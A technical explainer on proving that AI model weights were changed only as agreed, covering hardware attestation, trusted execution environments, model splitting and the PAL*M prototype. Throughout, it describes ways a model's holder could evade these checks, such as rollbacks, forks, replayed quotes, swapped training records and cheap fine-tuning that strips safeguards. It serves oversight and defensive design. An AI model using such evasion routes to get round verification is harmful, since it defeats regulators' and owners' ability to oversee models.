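# Proving that a model has been changed only as the rules allow: hardware controls and code attestation

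## What the holder of a model has to prove

An AI model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and enough computers can copy it, train it further or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, without an outsider seeing any of it. A company or government that sets rules for how a model may change therefore needs evidence that the holder has followed them. Researchers and chip makers have proposed two kinds of mechanism to provide it. In remote attestation, a machine signs a statement of which code it is running, using a key that its hardware protects. Hardware controls stop any other code from changing the weights. Together, they could let the holder show that every change followed the agreed rules.

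The *holder* has physical possession of the model and the machines, and has to prove compliance to the *verifier*, an outsider such as a regulator, an auditor, a treaty partner or the model's owner. The verifier sees only what the holder sends. The holder's administrators can edit a log, swap one file for another or run a second machine without telling the verifier, so an ordinary change log is no stronger evidence than the holder's word.

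The verifier also cannot rely on forbidden changes being large enough to notice, and would miss small ones by monitoring only electricity use. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which further training on ten hostile examples, for less than 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training. He also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. European Commission guidelines place duties on those who modify a general-purpose model only if the modification is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes far too little computing power to count as significant.

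### A bank and a treaty

Suppose a developer sells a proprietary model to a bank that wants to run it in its own data centre because customer records may not leave the building. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for this arrangement. The weights arrive encrypted, and a key service releases the key only after the machine has proved that it runs approved software. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, as users of the technique for protecting weights on customers' premises. Because NVIDIA is describing its own product, this is evidence that the arrangement is on sale, but little evidence of how well it works.

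NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibility among three parties. The model provider defines the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key. The customer decides which data goes in and where the answers go. The operator keeps the machines running and never gets readable weights. This design covers running a model, not changing it. Suppose, though, that the customer is a bank whose contract also lets it train the model further on its own records, as long as the safeguards survive. The bank would then have to prove that they had survived, and the model provider would have to check the changes without being allowed to see the data used to make them.

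In the other case, which is still hypothetical, two governments agree on a model and on how either may change it, and each keeps a copy in its own data centre. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) mentions research collaboration between state-backed institutes as a possible use for techniques that divide control of a model among several parties. Gomes argues that AI governance will probably need a multilateral body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

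The two cases differ in how far the holder might go to defeat the protections. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through timing, power draw and the like. A software company can perhaps accept those gaps, since it can sue the bank. A treaty partner has nobody to sue, and the state it is checking has chip laboratories and plenty of time, so evidence that satisfies the software company may be of little use to the treaty partner.

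### What counts as a modification

A modification is any operation that turns one set of weights into another. *Fine-tuning* is further training on new data. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits, so that the model fits on smaller or cheaper chips. *Pruning* deletes weights that contribute little, and *merging* combines the weights of two models, for instance by averaging them. Reuel and colleagues also describe *unlearning*, which is meant to remove the influence of particular training data, and direct editing, which changes specific things the model has learned. Some of these are routine engineering. If the rules did not permit quantization, for example, the bank would break them by quantizing the model to fit its hardware.

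An *adapter* is a harder case because this small add-on changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen. In the common method LoRA (low-rank adaptation), training produces two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and the model computes with $W + AB$ instead of the original matrix $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and the adapter has rank 16, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. The holder can keep the adapter in a separate file and load it at run time, so a check of the original file alone would show no change. Any useful rule has to treat the base weights and whatever the machine adds to them as one object.

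Many things besides the weights affect a model's behaviour. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation. Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers, and tools let the model search the web or run code. Switching off a filter may change what users receive more than any fine-tuning would. In NVIDIA's scheme, the application developer is responsible for handling prompts, which happens outside the protected model. Parties who care about behaviour therefore need rules that explicitly cover this configuration as well as the weights.

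### Hash, signature, encryption, trusted execution environment

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a public procedure. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same bits, changing one digit gives different ones, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. When a machine hashes code, data or weights to record what they are, the result is called a *measurement*. Comparing two hashes shows only whether the files are identical. If they differ, the hashes don't show whether the change is one harmless digit or a missing safeguard.

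A *digital signature* ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key, which produces signatures, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone or something with access to the private key and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the message is true. If the model's holder could use the private key freely, it could sign an invented history as easily as a real one, so attestation schemes keep the key inside the chip.

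*Encryption* scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encrypted weights on a disk are useless to a thief without the key. But ordinary processors compute on readable numbers, so the weights have to be decrypted to run the model, and the holder could then access them because the holder owns the machine.

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is meant to get around this. It is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter from outside. The processor isolates the TEE's memory from the operating system and every other program, so the protection depends on the security of the chip. The processor can also issue a signed report of what is running inside. Intel and AMD sell server processors that protect an entire virtual machine this way, and NVIDIA's H100 extended the approach to AI accelerators.

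### Four claims inside one

Call the agreed starting model $M_0$ and the present one $M_n$. The holder wants to show that $M_n$ descends from $M_0$ through steps

$$M_i = f_i(M_{i-1}, D_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

and that the rules permit each of them. Here $f_i$ is the operation and $D_i$ is whatever else went into it: training data, settings, a second model in the case of a merge. The ordered record of versions and operations is the model's *lineage*. The rules are a test $P(f_i, D_i, M_{i-1}, M_i)$ that returns yes or no. It takes the new version as an input because a rule may well concern the result, as when the contract demands that the model still pass a safety evaluation. For the bank, $M_1$ might be the model after fine-tuning on loan correspondence and $M_2$ the same model after quantization.

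This looks like one statement, but it contains four claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

*The recorded steps happened.* The holder must prove that the file with the hash of $M_1$ is what the fine-tuning program produced from $M_0$ and the loan letters. A verifier could in principle repeat the computation and compare hashes, but it would need the weights, a setup that reproduces every rounding error, and the bank's confidential loan letters, which the bank will not hand over. The practical alternative is a trustworthy component inside the machine that records the computation as it runs.

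The holder has to prove that each step was permitted, because even an accurate record can describe a forbidden act. To check this, the verifier needs rules it can compare with the record, such as a list of approved programs and datasets. A rule like "Use only this training program" is easy to check, but "Do not weaken the safeguards" is much harder because it requires testing the resulting model, and those tests can miss problems.

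*No other step was possible on this hardware.* If the bank has a readable copy of $M_1$, it can fine-tune that copy on the same machine overnight and report nothing. Every step in the lineage it shows the developer will still be true and permitted. No list of events, even a signed one, can rule out an unlisted event. The evidence has to come from how the system is built. Either the weights stay encrypted outside approved code, or the accelerator blocks all other code, as in proposals for governed chips (accelerators with added hardware that checks or enforces rules). Even then, the claim covers only the machines in question, not copies that have already left them.

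The holder must prove that *the version in use is the latest one*. Suppose $M_2$ fixes a dangerous flaw in $M_1$. The bank could return to $M_1$ (a *rollback*), and the old signatures on $M_1$ would still be valid. Or it could derive two different models from $M_1$ and show the developer only the safer one (a *fork*). To rule out both, the verifier needs a record that cannot be returned to an earlier state and fresh evidence from the machine that is answering requests now.

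### Sharing control instead

A verifier might prefer to hold a veto instead of requiring proof. Reuel and colleagues use the term *shared model governance* for arrangements in which several parties must all agree before a model can be trained or used. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes doing this with little extra computation by splitting the network and giving each party a piece. In the paper's example, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest, so neither can run or train the whole model alone. To train it, Alice passes the data through her layer and sends the results to Bob. Bob completes the computation, works out the error, traces it back through his layers and returns the corrections that Alice needs for hers.

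The security of the scheme depends on how hard it is to regrow the missing piece. Martic and colleagues defined this as

$$\text{MC-hardness}(\alpha) = \inf_{T'} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C'_{T'}(\ell_\alpha)}{C_T(\ell_\alpha)}\right].$$

The denominator is the number of training steps that the original model needed to reach a given level of performance $\ell_\alpha$, with $\alpha = 1$ for its best. The numerator is the number that an attacker needs to reach the same level with retraining procedure $T'$, starting from the pieces it has. A value of 1 means that those pieces save the attacker no training steps. The team trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, wiped one layer or block of each and retrained. For the two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, full recovery took about 40% of the original number of training steps. The number of missing parameters made little difference.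 Partial recovery often took far fewer steps, particularly for ResNet50, whose skip connections carry information past each block. Today's language models also have skip connections. The 40% is an upper bound, because the team tried only a handful of retraining methods and others might need fewer steps.

A bank would not pay 40% of the cost of a frontier model for a copy, though it might pay less for a slightly worse one. A state might pay the full 40%. Bob can veto a pass, but he receives the output of Alice's layer and not her data, so he cannot easily tell a permitted training set from a forbidden one.

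*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the idea for networks of volunteers who train a model together. The system periodically multiplies the weights on one side of each cut by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse. The whole model still computes the same function, but pieces an attacker collects at different times no longer fit together. In tests on models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning mismatched pieces back into a working model took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. The protection assumes that the attacker controls a small fraction of the computers, but our bank and our state control all of theirs.

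Cryptography offers a stricter kind of sharing. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *secure multi-party computation*, the parties hold each number only as shares, which reveal nothing separately, and calculate on them jointly. Martic and colleagues put the computational overhead per multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for secure multi-party computation. Reuel and colleagues, citing work from 2019 to 2023, report that even the best encrypted deep learning is about 100 times slower than unencrypted deep learning.

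A hundredfold slowdown now looks optimistic for language models of useful size. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100 took 366 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. The same chip processes an unencrypted prompt of that length in a fraction of a second. Training is even slower. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 650 seconds for fine-tuning a two-layer model with a batch of 16 examples, eight times faster than the previous best method. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) extrapolates from that previous method to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model by current standards, and estimates about 2,820 seconds per training example, or more than four and a half years for one pass over 52,000 examples.

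Homomorphic encryption has other obstacles besides speed. Fan and colleagues aim to hide the user's prompt, so they leave the weights readable on the server. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also assume that the server follows the protocol, but a holder under suspicion cannot be trusted to do so. Even if the weights are encrypted, homomorphic encryption alone does not show which calculation the holder performed on them.

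The remaining option is the TEE. Reuel and colleagues suggest that several parties might upload a program to the protected environment, where the chip would give all of them evidence of what is running before they entrust anything to it. They called the approach hypothetical and asked for proofs of concept. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) now provides a prototype of attested modification. It ran fine-tuning and quantization inside a TEE spanning an Intel processor and an H100, and had the hardware sign hashes of the inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 52,000 examples took four and a half hours, and measuring and signing added at most 2.27% to the fine-tuning time of any model tested. In exchange for this speed, the method requires trust in the chip makers, and its threat model excludes physical attacks. The prototype also mainly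 addresses whether the recorded steps happened. A holder with a readable copy of the weights could fine-tune it outside the protected environment, and the signatures would not reveal this.

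## How a machine proves which code it is running

The hardware's signature can replace the holder's word only if the holder cannot choose what the hardware signs. Suppose the bank runs the purchased model on an Intel server. Its administrators control the *hypervisor*, the program that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them, so they could start an altered virtual machine and present it as the approved one. Remote attestation therefore has to record the virtual machine's contents without relying on the software that started it.

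### From launch to quote

Intel calls its version of the technology Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and calls a protected virtual machine a *trust domain*. A small Intel program, the TDX module, runs between the hypervisor and the trust domain. A loader checks Intel's signature on the module, records the module's hash in the hardware and places it in memory that other software cannot access.

The hypervisor still supplies the virtual machine's starting image. As each page goes in, the module adds the page's hash to a register that the hypervisor cannot overwrite, according to a white paper from Intel. The register's final value is the launch measurement. If an administrator slips a back door into the image, the virtual machine will still start, but with a different measurement.

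The starting image often contains little more than firmware, which loads an operating system, which in turn loads the program that runs or trains the model. Four runtime registers cover these later stages. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register by the rule

$$R_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA384}\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{SHA384}(\text{event})\big),$$

where the event is whatever the stage is recording, such as a program file, and $\|$ joins two strings of bits. Phala's *Attestation Fields*, from a company that hosts such machines, gives this formula for the last of the four registers. Software can add to a register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a program that starts later cannot erase the record of what came before it. The bank sends the verifier a log of the events along with the register values, and the verifier recomputes the chain.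 If the bank has deleted an entry from the log, the result will not match.

To prove what it is, the program requests a report from the module and passes in up to 64 bytes of its own data. The processor combines this data with the measurements and information about its own state. The *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for such evidence from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, also uses the measurement names below.

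| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX module |
| MRTD | Hash of the virtual machine's starting contents |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Running hashes of code and data that came later |
| Attributes | Settings, including whether the machine allows debugging |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the program inside supplies |
| Security version numbers | Patch level of the processor and the TDX module |

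The processor then protects the report with a *message authentication code*, a checksum that nobody can compute or check without a secret key. That key stays inside the processor, so a remote verifier cannot check the checksum. Intel therefore adds a signing component, the *quoting enclave*, which runs in its own protected memory on the same server. It uses a processor instruction to confirm the checksum, then signs the report with a private key backed by Intel's certificates. Anyone with those certificates can check the signed report, called a *quote*.

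The bank's operating system carries the report from the trust domain to the quoting enclave and carries the quote back. The bank can therefore block a quote, but it cannot alter one without invalidating the checksum or the signature.

### What the verifier checks

A genuine quote could still be old. The bank might save a quote in March and keep sending it after changing the software in April. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, a *nonce*, which the program has to include in its 64 bytes. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) notes that the attestation standard also allows timestamps from synchronized clocks and shared markers that change at intervals. A nonce suits a suspicious verifier better, because the verifier generates it and doesn't have to trust anyone's clock.

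The same 64 bytes can tie the quote to a particular connection. Otherwise the bank could forward the challenge to a compliant machine, return that machine's quote and do the real work somewhere else. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how the AI company does this in its encrypted model service. The virtual machine generates a key pair when it starts and puts the public key into the report data. Customers encrypt their requests with that key, so only the machine the quote describes can read them.

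Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* lists four main checks. The verifier follows the certificates from the quote's signature up to Intel's root certificate, which shows that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote. It compares the security version numbers with the lowest it accepts, to reject machines with known flaws. It compares the measurements with its reference values. Finally, it checks that the report data contains its nonce and any public key it expects.

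This process needs Intel's continuing involvement. The holder has to register each server with Intel before it can produce acceptable quotes, and again after adding or replacing a processor. The registration data can travel through a separate computer, so a government could keep the server off the internet. The verifier needs current lists of revoked certificates and accepted versions, which expire 30 days after download. After a security update, the server receives a new attestation key so that a verifier can tell an updated machine from an outdated one.

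AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP, in which a separate security processor measures the virtual machine. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, explains that the processor hashes the contents and layout of the starting memory pages into a *launch digest*. The virtual machine's owner can supply a signed statement of the expected digest, which the security processor compares with the real one. AMD's certificates then serve the same purpose as Intel's do for a quote.

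### Who sends what to whom

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues at the IETF) provides the standard vocabulary for these exchanges. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the machine's ability to do so. The *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values and issues a result, and the *relying party* acts on the result, for instance by sending the machine confidential data. In the bank's case, the server is the attester, Intel and NVIDIA are endorsers and the model's developer is the relying party. The developer can also be the verifier or leave the checking to a service.

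RFC 9334 describes two routes for the evidence. In the *background-check model*, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result that it can show to any number of relying parties.

Cohere uses both. For AMD servers, a program on the customer's computer sends the nonce and checks the processor's evidence. For Intel servers, the evidence goes to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service, which issues a signed token valid for a few minutes.

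For the bank and the developer, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. A treaty partner has more reason to insist on running its own verifier, because otherwise it must trust whoever issues the passport. Intel offers proof that its checking service runs unmodified code, but the proof consists of quotes from Intel processors. It may expose a rogue operator of the service, but it doesn't protect against Intel itself. Running its own verifier doesn't end the partner's dependence on manufacturers either. Even on AMD servers, Cohere's program relies on an NVIDIA service to check the GPU.

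### Adding the accelerator

The GPU does most of a language model's arithmetic and holds the model's weights in its memory. A quote from the CPU covers the virtual machine, including the NVIDIA driver inside it, but not the GPU itself. The bank chooses which GPU to install, so it could use one with altered firmware, or leave the protection switched off, and read the weights from the GPU's memory. RFC 9334 calls a machine like this a *composite device* and requires the verifier to appraise every part.

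*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200. During start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from measurements of its boot hardware and signs the public half with an identity key embedded in the chip. The virtual machine then sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and its measurements. The verifier checks the certificate chain and checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's lists of correct measurements for those versions, and compares them with the measurements in the report. A full match indicates that the GPU is genuine, is in confidential mode, and has firmware that NVIDIA recognizes.

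The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a secret key through a protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). They use the key to encrypt the data between them, so the bank's hypervisor can carry the traffic but cannot read it.

This session also helps to tie the two reports together. Without a link between them, the bank could submit a good CPU quote from one server and a good GPU report from another. If the approved code in the virtual machine checks the GPU at the other end of the session and stops if the check fails, then a CPU quote showing that this code is running also indirectly covers the GPU. The virtual machine can also forward the GPU's report with its own, as in the system that Schambach and colleagues built, where a central service examines both. A server with eight GPUs needs eight such checks.

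### What a matching measurement leaves open

Suppose the approved training program has a bug that writes readable weights to an ordinary disk. A machine running it will still pass every check, because its measurement matches the approved one. A matching measurement shows which program is running, but not whether that program is correct.

Someone therefore has to read the source code and then establish that the measured program came from it. That requires a *reproducible build*, a way of compiling software that turns the same source into exactly the same bits each time. Ordinary builds often fail at this because they insert dates or file paths. With a reproducible build, each of the two governments could compile the training program on its own computers and use the resulting measurement as a reference value, without trusting the other's copy. Cohere states that it builds its service this way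 and publishes the approved measurements in signed releases, and customers can test this claim by rebuilding the software. The GPU's firmware is harder to check. NVIDIA's signed reference values show that NVIDIA approved a version, but a verifier without the source has to trust the firmware's contents.

A quote also covers only what the machine has measured. If an approved program loads whatever weights it finds on the disk, the measurement is the same for the original model and for one without safeguards. Sokolov argues that the machine must also hash the model and add that hash to a register. He tested this on a simulated TPM, a security chip with measurement registers much like those of TDX. When he substituted a different model hash, the comparison with the reference values failed, and when he replayed an old quote, the nonce did not match. The experiment demonstrates only the protocol,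 because it used a stand-in hash instead of a real model file and a simulated chip provides no protection.

Even a complete measurement at launch may not describe the machine an hour later. Schambach and colleagues point out that many data centres manage their programs with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line with full privileges inside a running confidential virtual machine. Nothing they type there changes the launch measurement. The researchers therefore measure the application as it runs, disable memory dumps and give secrets only to the application that passes. For the bank, this means the approved image has to lock out the bank's own administrators.

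An attacker can also get in through a program's inputs. A malformed file may overwrite part of the memory and make an approved program follow the attacker's instructions. A new quote may not reveal the attack, because the runtime registers contain only what software has added to them. Huang and colleagues built a defence that hashes every input in order and keeps the running hash at a higher privilege level than the program, so a compromised program cannot rewrite it. The user computes the same hash from the inputs they meant to send, and a mismatch shows that the program received different inputs. The method slowed the training of a small GPT-2 language model by 0.47%, but the slowdown reached 18.3% for one small image classifier answering requests.

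The method requires the verifier to know all the inputs. Treaty partners who train on an agreed public dataset could meet that condition, but the bank's developer could not because it is not allowed to see the loan letters.

### Speed and scale

Three papers from 2026 compare language models with and without confidential mode, all under Intel TDX. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests by a Mozilla team on a single H100. Schambach and colleagues used a single H200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a server with eight B200s, from the generation after Hopper. Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting low overhead.

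| Paper | Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, inference | Throughput overhead of 35% to 63% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B, inference | Throughput about 15% and 17% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, inference with standard software | Throughput 34% to 39% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, inference with patched software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
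| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), inference with patched software | Throughput about 3% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers | Each step takes 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training the same model in 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |

The wide range of results for inference (running a finished model) on the B200 comes mostly from software. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, and standard serving software leaves the GPU idle while each new piece of text travels back to the CPU. Asad and Grunseid removed most of the loss by submitting the work in large prepared batches and moving the copying to a separate thread. The 3% loss for eight GPUs applies to fairly long answers. With answers of 256 tokens, or roughly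 200 words, the loss was 14%.

The larger slowdowns in the other two papers may have the same cause, but Wang and colleagues did not measure what took the extra time. They found that Qwen3-30B reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it, so an operator who plans capacity from a lightly loaded test could have too little.

Training is the more important case for a model that changes, and its overhead is harder to remove. GPUs that train a model together exchange results at every step over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Confidential mode encrypts this traffic, which reduced the bandwidth by 10% to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests, though the arithmetic ran at full speed. Training with 8-bit numbers speeds up the arithmetic but not the exchange, so the encrypted exchange takes up a larger share of each step.

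Saving a new version of the model adds little overhead. In confidential mode, data moves between a B200 and the CPU at about 10 gigabytes per second, so copying out a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers (140 gigabytes) through one GPU's link would take about 14 seconds. Training methods that constantly move data between the GPU and the CPU's memory would slow down much more.

The bank could probably tolerate a 13% slowdown, because its fine-tuning may well fit on one server. Two governments retraining a frontier model would need far more machines, and none of the three papers measured anything larger than a single server. Rack-scale systems connect dozens of GPUs through NVLink, and the eight-GPU results do not show how much encryption would slow a system of that size.

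GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this route, so the data has to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the second GPU. They did not measure the delay. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, would reopen the direct route by bringing the GPU and the network card inside the protected environment, but the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system in June 2026.

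## Attesting a single modification

A quote shows which program a machine is running. To prove that the bank's new model came from the purchased one through approved fine-tuning, the program must also record its inputs and outputs. PAL\*M, the prototype that Chantasantitam and colleagues published in January 2026, does this inside a TDX virtual machine with an H100 attached.

### What the quote covers

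The paper uses the term *weight optimization* for operations that turn a trained model into another one, such as fine-tuning, quantization and pruning. In slightly simplified notation, the new model is

$$M_{\text{new}} = f_t(M_{\text{old}}, K, C, [L, D]).$$

The operation type $t$ selects the function $f_t$ from a list of known functions. $K$ is the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that a language model reads, and $C$ is the training configuration, with settings such as the learning rate. The square brackets mark inputs that only some operations need: an existing adapter $L$ and a dataset $D$. The quote covers the hashes

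$$h(M_{\text{new}}),\; h(M_{\text{old}}),\; h(K),\; h(C),\; h(t),\; [h(L),\; h(D)],$$

together with the GPU's own attestation report if the GPU did any of the work.

Each hash removes an opportunity to cheat. If the quote omitted the configuration, for example, the bank could run the approved program on approved data with a learning rate so high that the training damaged the safeguards. If the quote omitted the old model, the bank could start from a model it had already altered.

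The bank starts a run by naming the operation and supplying the inputs and a *challenge*, a value that later helps show when the run took place. The hypervisor saves these on an ordinary disk. The approved program loads the model into protected memory, hashes it there, trains it with the GPU and hashes the result before releasing it. Administrators therefore cannot present one model for hashing and another for training. The program then puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes in the quote's report data. That field holds only 64 bytes, enough for two SHA-256 hashes, so in practice the program would have to put a hash of the whole list there and send the list itself alongside the quote.

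The developer does not have to be online during this process. Any number of verifiers can check the quote later, which is why Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend using a timestamp as the challenge instead of a verifier's nonce. The timestamp should come from a clock that the developer trusts, because one chosen by the bank proves little. The bank could also fine-tune the model twenty times with different random seeds and present only the version it liked best. That version's quote would be valid but would contain no information about the other nineteen.

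The developer sees only a hash of the loan letters and can't tell from it what they contain. PAL\*M can also attest statistics about a dataset, such as how often each word occurs, so an approved program could examine the letters inside the protected machine and sign a summary. The rules would have to address separately whether a dataset with an acceptable summary produces a safe model.

### From single quotes to a lineage

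Two quotes fit together when the model that came out of one operation is the model that went into the next. With invented hashes, shortened to two characters, the bank's records might look like this:

| Operation | Hash of model going in | Hash of model coming out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on loan letters | 3f | a8 |
| Quantization | a8 | 51 |
| Answering a customer | 51 | none |

The developer knows that 3f is the hash of the model it sold and can follow the hashes from there to the model that answered the customer. If the bank had edited the weights after quantization, the last row would have a different input hash, and no quote would list that hash as an output. The bank could not produce the missing quote, because no approved program performs the edit.

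*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) described such chains earlier for small classifiers. It uses separate programs to attest a dataset's statistics, a training run, a test score and an individual answer. The verifier keeps a list of what each program may attest, so a program approved for measuring accuracy cannot be used to attest a training run. Laminator uses Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, and it runs only on the CPU. Its largest model had 14.7 million parameters. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, but the training itself was very slow, taking 59 hours for a text classifier with 2 million parameters. PAL\*M, from the same research group, extends the method to GPUs and language models.

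*Atlas*, by the Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), instead puts the hash of each input's attestation into the output's attestation. The latest attestation therefore identifies the whole history behind it, whereas matching model hashes identifies only the files. This matters if two histories end in the same file, for instance because someone copied a model and falsely described its origin. Atlas stores the attestations in an append-only log, and a verifier can trace them back as far as its policy requires.

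The Atlas prototype fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, with less than 8% overhead in tests that Spoczynski and colleagues call preliminary. It did not attest the GPU. It also hashed whole files, and Chantasantitam and colleagues object that this allows tampering when a program reads more data from disk during training.

The training data need their own chain of attestations. Suppose the two governments have agreed on a public dataset and know its hash. Training programs rarely use such a dataset as it stands. They first tokenize the text and cut it into pieces of equal length, which changes the hash. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* shows how PAL\*M links the two versions. One quote attests that an approved program turned the agreed dataset into the processed one, and the training quote then refers to the processed version.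 PAL\*M sometimes uses a special kind of hash for training data, so a further quote, called a *proof of binding*, may be needed to show that an ordinary hash and a special one belong to the same dataset.

### Reading data from an untrusted disk

The special hash is for datasets too large to fit into protected memory. The program can load a smaller dataset, hash it once and use it safely. But training datasets can exceed 800 gigabytes, and popular software leaves them on the disk, which the bank controls, and fetches each record as needed. If the program hashed the dataset at the start and read it again during training, the bank could swap some records in between. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* attack.

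The program therefore has to hash each record as it uses it. An ordinary running hash, like the one in the TDX registers, depends on the order of the records. Training programs shuffle their data, so each shuffle would produce a different hash and the verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with.

PAL\*M uses a *multiset hash*, which gives the same result in any order. A multiset is a collection in which items can repeat but order does not matter. The program converts each record into a number and multiplies the numbers:

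$$\text{MSH}(S) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{n_b}.$$

Here $S$ is the multiset of records, $h(b)$ is the number for record $b$, and $n_b$ is how many times $b$ occurs. The multiplication takes place in a finite field, which for a prime $q$ means keeping only the remainder after division by $q$.

If $q = 101$ and three records have hashes 5, 7 and 11, the product of the hashes is 385, which leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by $q$. Reading the records in the order 11, 5, 7 also gives 82. If the bank alters the last record so that its hash becomes 12, the product is 420 and the remainder is 16. If it supplies the first record twice and withholds the second, the product is $5 \times 5 \times 11 = 275$ and the remainder is 73. The program needs to store only the running product modulo $q$, however large the dataset is.

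With such small numbers, a forger could easily find other records that give 82, such as ones with hashes 1, 35 and 11. The prototype uses a 2,048-bit prime, and its security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which also underlies several common encryption methods.

Because the product does not depend on the order of the records, the bank could also choose the order of training. For example, it could supply record 9 when the program requests record 3, and record 3 when the program requests record 9. The program would still read every record once, so the product would be unchanged. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite evidence that order can affect a model's fairness. They therefore hash each record together with its index, the number under which the program requested it. Record 9 combined with index 3 gives a different hash from record 9 combined with index 9, so the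 swap changes the final product.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. If an operation uses only part of a dataset, the paper suggests a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes that lets the program check any record against the hash at the top. The number of hashes per check grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

### What the measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each experiment five times on one H100 and an Intel Xeon server, with 128 gigabytes of memory for the virtual machine. For fine-tuning, they trained LoRA adapters. The comparison runs also used TDX, so the percentages below include only the overhead of hashing and signing, not the additional overhead of confidential mode.

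| Operation | Data location | Without attestation | With attestation | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | Memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.19% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | Disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | No dataset | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 4.81% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% |
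| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions | Disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.24% |
| Computing a dataset's statistics | Disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% |

The reported overhead is a share of the total time. Compared with the run without attestation, computing the statistics took about 74% longer.

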